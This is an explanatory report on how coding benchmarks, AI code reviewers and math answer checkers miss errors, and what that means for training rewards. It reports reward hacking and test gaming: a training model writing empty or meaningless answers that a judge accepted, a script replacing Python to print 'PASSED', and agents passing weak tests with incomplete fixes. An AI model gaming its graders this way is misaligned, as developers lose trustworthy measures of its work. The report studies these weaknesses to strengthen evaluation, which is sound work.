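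OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch. The first set, labeled FAIL_TO_PASS in the benchmark's files, contains tests that fail on the original code and must pass after the patch. The second, PASS_TO_PASS, contains tests that pass on the original code and must keep passing, which shows that the patch has not broken anything they cover. A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both sets.

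The tests in the first set come from the pull request that fixed the issue. The pull request's author wrote them to confirm that fix, and had little reason to guard against mistakes that somebody else might make in fixing the same issue. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that a test that fails before a fix and passes after it distinguishes only those two versions of the program. It may cover only one example of what the issue requires.

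OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 tasks as a human-validated subset of SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and removed those with serious problems. But they screened for problems that make good patches fail, such as vague issues and overly specific tests. The screening was much less suited to finding tests that let bad patches through.

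### A patch that fixes one function out of two

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its `escape()` function rewrites characters that have a special meaning in web pages, and the task django-11276 changes the format of its output. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in text into links. It reverses the escaping before it processes an address, so it has to recognise the new format too. For example, if `escape()` used to write an apostrophe as `&#39;` and now writes `&#x27;`, a version of `urlize()` that recognises only the old code will leave the new one in the middle of the address.

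The developer's patch updated both `escape()` and `urlize()`, but an agent called Trae updated only `escape()`. The developer's test checks the output of `escape()`, which is the same with either patch, and no test runs `urlize()` on text in the new format. Trae's patch therefore passes, and the benchmark counts the task as resolved.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, found this gap without needing to examine Trae's patch. They took the developer's patch, made a small change to the `urlize()` part that altered its behaviour, and ran the tests, which still passed. They then had a language model write a test that the developer's patch passes and the altered version fails. Trae's patch also fails this new test, which runs the two functions one after the other and checks the final address.

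For 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), the same procedure produced at least one altered patch that passed all the original tests. In a sample of 77 such tasks, the most common weakness, found in 43, was that the tests used too few inputs. For example, one fix was supposed to pass several security settings to a database program, but the test used only one configuration. In 15 tasks, the tests skipped one of the paths through the patched code. In another 13, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result.

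The 77% is the share of tasks whose tests passed at least one patch with a deliberately planted error. It doesn't measure how often agents' own incorrect patches pass. To test that, Li and colleagues ran the ten highest-ranked agents' patches against 1,014 new tests covering 211 tasks, and the agents' success rates fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

### Strengthening the tests with wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests more aggressively and found more failures. Their method uses GPT-5 and has four steps:

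1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the developer's patch and the existing tests, and writes additional tests. It then reviews its own tests and loosens any that are tied to the developer's patch, such as a test that requires the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds the lines of code that bear on the patch, a technique called slicing. Starting from each changed line, it goes back to the lines that set the variables used there and forward to the lines that use the results, without leaving the function or class. If no test runs one of these lines, GPT-5 writes a test that does.
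3. GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches for each task, which must pass the original tests while behaving differently from the developer's patch. Three language models then vote on whether each patch concerns the issue and really does behave differently.
4. If a wrong patch passes the enlarged suite, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it and accepts the developer's patch. If a patch that the three models judged equivalent to the developer's fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

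One of the wrong patches concerns a file format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. Under the issue's requirements, the program should accept commands and this word in any mix of upper and lower case. The patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes the original test suite because those tests contain only the first two.

The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Yu and colleagues collected these patches, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's share of tasks resolved fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

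Targeting wrong patches improved the tests more than slicing did. The tests from GPT-5's first attempt rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 tasks. Making sure the tests ran every relevant line raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the value that line gets wrong.

The paper describes all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, but the evidence is indirect because the verdict comes from the new tests. Two of the authors read 100 of the rejected patches to classify their faults, and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Some cases are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they passed along a database password without converting it to a string, which fails if the password is a number. The issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords,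 so these patches count as missed errors only if Django is supposed to accept such passwords.

Manual inspection of the new tests also found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the developer's particular fix, despite the two steps meant to prevent this. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The developer's fix displays the data safely and happens to cut it off at 42 characters. The issue includes no length limit, but a new test rejected any output longer than 42 characters, even from patches that fixed the crash.

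Yu and colleagues corrected or removed these tests, and the figure of 2,184 comes from the corrected suite. Without the 53 tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, about 15% of the patches. The paper reports the 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how many good patches the uncorrected tests would have rejected.

### What maintainers would merge

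The test suites above check a patch's behaviour, but a project's maintainers also consider whether the patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and belongs where the author put it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in a March 2026 study. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

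The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. But on average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of taste.

METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and would have its patch merged on 25%, the gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 raises the acceptance rate to about 37% and narrows the gap to 23 points. The actual gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

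The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with a good AI patch as with a good human one. METR also notes that reviewers may have recognised some patches as already merged, which would make the baseline too high and the true gap smaller than 24 points. The standard error does not include this uncertainty or the uncertainty from having only 47 human patches.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, and others fixed it but broke other code. Both are functional failures like the one in django-11276. A third group worked but had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. The 24 points include all three groups, so they are not an estimate of how often the tests pass a faulty program and can't be compared directly with the 20% from SWE-ABS.

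The mix of reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had only quality problems, while the older model's had more often failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

Poor code quality is a missed error if the task is to supply a patch the project can merge, but not if the task is only to stop a program from crashing. The benchmark has no test for quality, and more tests of behaviour would not detect poor quality. A style checker would catch some of the problems and a reviewer could catch more, which is one reason for the interest in AI code reviewers.

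METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing patches that maintainers would merge. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and METR asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen with newer models, but METR considers that finding weak because it depends on which models the trend includes.

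### Tests that require what the issue never states

METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, which suggests that false alarms are rare. But with so few issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

OpenAI found far more false alarms when it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for functions that the issue did not request in 18.8%.

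In one task, the agent must change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it takes type hints into account when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails as soon as the tests load. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library. The agent sees the description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

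The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in the same way. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that some failures were undeserved, because these tests are used to grade its own models.

A model can pass tests like these from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model recalled from Django's release history in its written reasoning. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

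In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Again, many tests were too strict, but some were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review with AI agents found them in only 4.1%. This is the largest difference between the two reviews, and it fits the suspicion that a missing check is harder to notice than an overly strict one.

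### Exchanging one error for the other

When a patch has to pass every test, each additional test can only shrink the set of accepted patches. With *n* tests, the accepted set is

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ ,

where *A*ᵢ contains the patches that pass test *i*. A new test can never bring back a correct patch that another test rejects, while deleting or loosening a test can only enlarge *A*. As with a model judge's extra rejections, a new test is a clear gain only if every patch it removes is faulty.

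This is hard to guarantee when the tests come from a single reference patch, as they do in both *Probe to Generate* and SWE-ABS. A new test has to accept the developer's patch and reject an altered one, so it can check for any difference between the two, whether or not the issue requires it. The developer's patch shows one acceptable behaviour but not which parts of it are optional, as the limit of 42 characters was.

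Li and colleagues try to remove such tests by rewriting the developer's patch in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discarding any new test that fails on a rewritten version. This catches a test that depends on a variable's name, but it would not catch the 42-character test, because every rewritten version would still cut the text off at 42 characters. They also ask a language model whether each test checks required behaviour or a detail of the implementation. That might catch the 42-character test, but somebody would then have to validate the model's judgement.

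Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, ran the experiment in the other direction, by loosening tests. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, first read each issue and its tests and judged whether the tests would fail some reasonable, correct patch. On held-out validation tasks, both models flagged 100 of 112 known to have overly strict tests and 4 of 94 believed to be fine. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. The two models then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

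In one flagged Django task, according to the issue, a date form should not crash when somebody enters an enormous year. The test requires the program to return exactly "0-0-0" for that entry. A patch that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the test.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the flagged tests to remove requirements that the issue did not establish. Each edited suite still had to reject the original code and accept both the developer's patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 patches by top-30 agents that had failed only the first set of tests, and 1,331 of them (61%) now passed.

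Some failed patches would have passed any weaker test, whether or not they were correct. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 120 of 417 failed patches (29%) then passed. Most of the 120 came from five tasks. In four of those, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so removing the requirement had let incomplete fixes pass.

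The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct patches, but it doesn't establish how many, since the authors inspected only a small sample of the patches that changed from fail to pass. One of the two models that had flagged the tests also loosened them, so the second stage is not an independent check on the first.

If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the 30 agents in that study by an average of 14.6 points. The two kinds of error could therefore offset each other and leave an agent's total score roughly right. That would help little if a developer used the tests as a training reward, because the model would still be rewarded for some incorrect patches and not for some correct ones.

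### Adding the missing requirement to the task

Another way to fix a false alarm caused by an unstated requirement is to state the requirement. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and the others work at the model developer Reflection AI. AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks in a final round of audits, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking all the flags.

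The instructions had to state any behaviour that a hidden test checked, but not how the developer achieved it. In one task, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repaired instructions state that the program should remove the ".app" ending. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's patch, then solved the task from the new text. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

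Over the whole project, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 tasks. Another 247 had faults in the grading setup, such as a script that ran unrelated tests. The team classified only 34 tasks as mainly having insufficient tests, and discarded 33 of them because the engineers did not write new tests. In one, the patch was supposed to add a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

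The original grading setup also let some agents pass regardless of what the tests contained, because it ran the tests in the same environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues show that a script can replace the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any source code. The new version applies each patch to a fresh copy of the environment. Wu and colleagues describe a similar fault in early research on automatic program repair, where a patched version of the PHP interpreter helped run the tests that judged it.

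Having an engineer solve the task from the repaired text is a good check for false alarms because it shows that a correct solution can pass without inside knowledge, but it doesn't show whether incorrect solutions also pass. The team confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but a half-finished patch like Trae's is much harder to reject. Yu and colleagues had applied their method to 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, and on 97 of them the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before. Some of those rejections may be false alarms, because they reported manually checking for overly specific tests only on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, 97 out of 150 is so much higher than 34 out of 731 that the repaired benchmark probably still contains weak tests.

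## AI code reviewers given the issue but not the tests

A stronger test suite still checks only what somebody thought to test. A reviewer who reads the issue and the patch can notice a problem that no test covers, and software teams increasingly give this job to language models. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how well such reviewers do on 90 patches that had already passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Because all 90 passed, the original tests have zero sensitivity to the wrong patches among them by construction, and any wrong patch that a reviewer rejects for the right reason contains an error the tests missed.

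### What the reviewers saw

The patches were public submissions by AI agents for tasks in Django. The first labels came from the stronger tests by Yu and colleagues. After rechecking every label, Shen and colleagues counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks, uses tools and writes before it answers. Each review took place in a sealed container with the full text of the issue and a copy of Django that included the patch. The model could read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests.

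The researchers withheld both sets of tests, the official fix, the label and the messages of the agent that wrote the patch, and they blocked internet access. In a generic prompt, they instructed the model to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to put remarks on style or speed in separate feedback. The specification therefore consisted of the issue, the existing code and a general instruction, with no list of task-specific checks.

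Shen and colleagues preregistered the Opus part of the study, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main reviews began. They predicted that Opus would accept fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. They also predicted that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high effort and raise the acceptance rate for wrong patches by at most 15 percentage points. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory, as are all the analyses below of the reviews' content.

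Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that reviews code this way, and Zhang is a member of the same project. The results do little to promote the tool.

### How many wrong patches got through

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
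| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

At high effort, Opus caught 30 of the 55 errors that the original tests had missed and raised 2 false alarms. A model judge can therefore catch some errors that a test suite misses. But every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, so none would be safe as the only check before a merge.

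The first two predictions for Opus held. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it accepted at low effort, and it accepted only 1 that it caught at low effort. Medium effort worked almost as well as high but cost only 20% less (comparing geometric means). Sonnet and Haiku gained more from going from medium to high effort.

At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any thinking, 12 of them correct and 6 wrong. A model that accepts patches without checking them also avoids false alarms, so having only two false alarms at low effort is not evidence of careful checking.

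How much a reviewer helps also depends on what share of the patches it receives are wrong. About one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, Opus at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted to about one in eleven.

A second reviewer would add less than if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. Opus at medium and Haiku at high accepted 21 of the same wrong patches, compared with the 13 or so expected by chance. Both models come from the same developer, so models from different developers might overlap less.

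### Rejections that name the defect

A reviewer can reject a wrong patch for a reason unrelated to its defect. Such a rejection is weaker evidence of detection, because a patch with the same defect and no other problem might have passed. Similarly, the refund checker did not detect a wrong refund period when it rejected an email for a wrong order number.

Shen and colleagues had two Claude models compare each rejection of a wrong patch with a description of the patch's known defect, which was nearly always the one the stronger tests check for. The reviewers named that defect in 146 (71%) of the 205 rejections, named part of it in 23 and gave some other reason in 36. Opus at high effort rejected 55% of the wrong patches, but it named the defect in only 22 of those 30 rejections, so its detection rate for the right reason was 40%.

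The share of rejections that were justified is probably higher than that 40%. In a separate check of 27 rejections of wrong patches, the coders found that 24 reported a real defect within the scope of the issue. The first comparison had scored 5 of those 24 as naming something else, which can happen when a patch has two defects and the tests check only one.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 identified the defect in their feedback and 106 raised no concern. Opus at high effort identified the defect in 14 of the 25 wrong patches it accepted. It rejected another 22 for the right reason, so it found the defect in 36 of 55 patches (65%).

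At low effort the same sum is 23, so more effort seems to have helped Opus find defects as well as act on them, though longer reviews may also just mention more things. A developer who reads only the verdict misses the 14 defects mentioned in the feedback, but anyone who reads the feedback still has to decide whether they matter.

No person checked this coding. The coders belong to the same family of models as the reviewers and may share their blind spots.

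### Tests that the reviewer writes

Of the 232 rejecting reviews, including the false alarms, 216 gave a concrete input with its output or a command with its result, which a developer can easily check. An acceptance is harder to support because a passing test may miss an error.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, give the example of a Django issue about whether the `isnull` lookup should reject values other than true and false. An agent's patch rejects any value that is `not in (True, False)`. This looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepts 1. A reviewer who tries the word "yes" will see it rejected and conclude that the patch works. The fault appears only if the reviewer thinks to try 1.

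Guo and colleagues had a language model write a test from the issue and the patch, and kept the test only if it failed on the unpatched code. By the benchmark's official tests, 82% of the patches that failed such a test were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. About 30% of all submissions that changed code were correct, so passing the test was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. These figures come from only about 20 patches, each checked with a single test.

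The Claude reviewers' ability to run code may also help explain why they raised few false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five older models a requirement and a short function, without tests, and found that they often rejected correct code. The models did so more often when asked to explain their judgment and propose a fix. The Claude reviewers also had to explain themselves, but they could run the code to check a suspected fault before reporting it, and their prompt told them to ignore minor faults.

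### Whether the requirement exists

The count of missed errors so far assumes that the labels are correct, but they are open to dispute. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 labels in the recheck. Seven patches went from wrong to correct because the failing test checked a detail of the official fix that the issue never specifies, such as the name of a helper function. An eighth went from wrong to correct because the test itself was broken. The other three went from correct to wrong because the official fix handles some input that the patch does not, and no test includes that input.

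The researchers made these changes after collecting the reviews, which could have favoured the reviewers. Under the original labels, Opus looks somewhat worse, accepting 55% of wrong patches at both medium and high effort, but the outcomes of the three predictions don't change.

A larger doubt is whether the 55 patches still labelled wrong are actually wrong, since the failing tests may check behaviour that the issue doesn't require. Opus 5.5, acting as a coder, judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the patches and did not for 32. It found 14 unclear, and the remaining 3 had no failing test to judge.

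If the 32 patches are in fact acceptable, Opus at high effort catches 15 of the 23 remaining wrong patches (65%) but also rejects 17 of the 67 acceptable ones (25%). The same verdicts that made it look lenient, with few false alarms, now make it look fairly good at catching wrong patches but rather strict with acceptable ones. Going from low to high effort would add 5 catches and 7 false alarms. With only 23 wrong patches, the data no longer clearly show that high effort beats low effort for any of the models.

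The coder judged what the issue requires, but a task can have requirements that its issue does not mention, such as keeping `urlize()` working after a change to `escape()`. Some of the 32 patches may violate an unstated requirement like this, and others may differ from the official fix only in a harmless choice. One model's judgement, made after the results were known, isn't enough to determine how many there are of each.

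The AI reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times across all settings. The coders found that 18 of these rejections pointed to a real defect that Django's official fix also has. They count as false alarms only because the official fix is the standard for labeling a patch correct.

The project's maintainers are the natural people to settle such disputes, since they decide what the software should do. But the maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches that their own projects had merged, so a single maintainer's decision would leave some doubt.

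### A fix the reviewer may remember

Withholding the official fix achieves little if the model saw it in training. To test whether Opus had, Shen and colleagues gave it only the text of each issue and asked it to write the fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that do not appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them.

At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it had recalled the fix completely and 31% when it had recalled only part, although one would expect remembering the fix to help, since the reviewer could compare the patch with it. Opus may accept a patch because it resembles the remembered fix, without checking where the two differ. Or the issues with well-known fixes may just be harder to review.

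The researchers did not run this test on Sonnet or Haiku. Even for Opus, the test does not show whether the reviewer would do better or worse on new private code, where it could not have memorized the fix.

### Bugs that people found for themselves

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the dispute over requirements by using bugs that somebody reported and a developer then fixed. Its 1,000 tasks come from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged, while the other half have bugs that people found only after the merge, so those bugs had escaped the original review and presumably the project's tests.

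The AI reviewer received the change and its description without being told that there was a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. Claude Opus 5, the best model, listed the known bug among its first five findings for 79.6% of bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later. It listed the bug first for 36.2% of the later group. The 64.2% figure is close to the 65% of defects that Opus 5.5 named in the Django experiment, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much. Both figures measure whether a review mentions the bug, which is easier than rejecting the change because of it.

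Extra effort helped here too. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of the bugs at its low setting and 57% at its maximum, which cost 23 times as much.

The study doesn't measure how often the reviewers raise false alarms, because every change contained a known bug and nobody judged whether the reviewers' other findings were right. Language models did much of the bug selection, though 37 of the 40 bugs checked by hand were valid. Most of the team work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the review software they used.

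Earlier AI reviewers did much worse on a related task. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the changes that introduced them, and the best systems found about a third of the bugs. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that assessed the tool only by how useful its comments seemed would not have learned how many bugs it missed.

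Yang and colleagues also found that, across six leading models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In most of the runs that missed the bug, the reviewer had therefore opened the right file.

In one case from Selenium, a browser-testing project, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do, rather than what it did. The judges made much the same mistake when they passed outdated internet standards because a record listed them as "in force".

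Reviewers also did better on bugs that were visible in the changed lines than on those that required knowledge of the rest of the project. Only 22.8% of the bugs in two large private codebases at one company were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Detection was up to 25.5% lower in the private codebases, and the difference in visibility accounted for about a fifth of that drop. Yang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer project-specific instructions and background documents, much as the shop's judge needed the returns policy.

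## Answer checkers used as training rewards in mathematics

The tests and reviewers described so far judged existing patches. Developers also use evaluators' verdicts to train models, which affects what the models write later. When an evaluator misses an error, the model still earns the reward and may make that error more often.

Researchers have studied this closely in mathematics, where many problems have a short answer that a program can compare with a key. Papers on the subject usually call the evaluator a verifier.

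### Training on a checker's verdicts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in a loop. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the others. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the adjustment for answer *i* depends on its advantage,

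*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 answers pass, the mean is 0.25, and the advantage is about 1.7 for the two that passed and −0.6 for the other six. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

An answer key specifies the result but not the argument, so a model that reaches the right number by invalid reasoning gets the full reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) count this as an error only if the designer wants valid reasoning. They also describe a logic benchmark with a similar gap in its specification. The task was to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule gave to individual cases. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), one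 model listed labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### One angle written in two ways

Suppose the task is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The answer key lists π/4, and a model answers 45°, which is the same angle.

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response. It normalises the answer and the key, for example by removing spaces and putting fractions into a standard form, and compares them. Unless somebody wrote a rule for converting degrees to radians, "45°" doesn't match "π/4" and the correct answer gets no reward. A model judge can do the conversion itself. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a small judge that multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and accepted the answer.

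Rule-based checkers also fail on much smaller differences. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false alarm, which can be identified without labelling. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the figures don't estimate how many correct answers go unrewarded in training.

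Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the key by one. One checker accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It accepted 16% of the wrong answers over all 1,287 tests, but this figure depends entirely on how many of the keys were large. A test set with only keys below 10,000 would not have revealed the fault.

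### A judge that improved on the test and failed in training

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers and model judges on a fixed set of 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the answer key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

The team tested three rule-based checkers on answers from the strongest model in the set. Around 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct. However, the simplest checker, which mostly matches strings, rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On the hardest dataset, the three rejected between 12% and 22%. The checkers also rejected correct answers from stronger models more often than those from weaker ones, which the paper attributes to the harder problems that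 only strong models solve. They may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve.

Model judges accepted some correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The team fine-tuned a small judge and tested it on answers the checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. On this evidence, the fine-tuned judge was the better one to use as a training reward.

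The team then trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with different checkers. In the runs with a judge, the judge saw only the answers that the rules had rejected. At its best, the model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with the rules alone, 57.3% with the original judge and 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to write answers that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Some were nearly empty, and others were long and meaningless.

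The judge's specification covered these missed errors. The judge had the key and an instruction to check whether the answer was equivalent to it, so accepting an empty answer was an error of judgement. The fixed test presumably contained few empty answers, because a model trying to solve a problem hardly ever writes one.

The original judge also accepted many answers of this kind in direct tests, but the training run that used it showed no sign of exploitation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If they are right, the absence of exploitation by one model is weak evidence that a stronger model won't exploit the same judge.

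Larger judges generally accepted fewer faulty answers, but a 72-billion-parameter judge specialised in mathematics still accepted 12% of them on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size. A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did much better, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o-based reward during training. The judges in the study are old, and GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so the exact rates matter less than the mismatch between the fixed test and training.

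### Errors as random noise

In this literature, a "positive" is an answer that the checker accepts, so a false positive is a missed error and a false negative is a false alarm. The false-positive rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate, *b*, is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the checker as if it flipped the true reward at random with these probabilities. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference between them is

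*J* = 1 − *a* − *b* .

Suppose the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.05, a difference of 0.75. If a share *q* of the answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.05 + 0.75*q*. Subtracting this mean leaves 0.75(1 − *q*) for a correct answer and −0.75*q* for a wrong one. With a perfect checker these would be 1 − *q* and −*q*, so the errors multiply the learning signal by 0.75. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the signal again but doesn't change its direction.

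In the terms used for the refund checker, *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how *J* affects a whole training run. In this analysis, when *J* is above zero, training eventually eliminates wrong answers, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers increase until they dominate. In experiments on Python programming tasks with randomly flipped rewards, the direction of learning also changed at zero.

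A checker that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones still has a *J* of 0.2, so the theory predicts that training will eventually succeed. But the derivation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass and all correct answers are equally likely to fail. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a real checker's errors can depend on the content of the answer, and Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may change during training.

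### Errors the model can seek out

Suppose there are 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and the error rates are the same as before. This time, the checker accepts all 25 wrong answers (5%) that have a certain feature and rejects the other 475. It still rejects 20% of the correct answers at random. *J* is still 0.75 because the average rates are the same, but an answer with the feature always passes, while a correct answer passes only 80% of the time.

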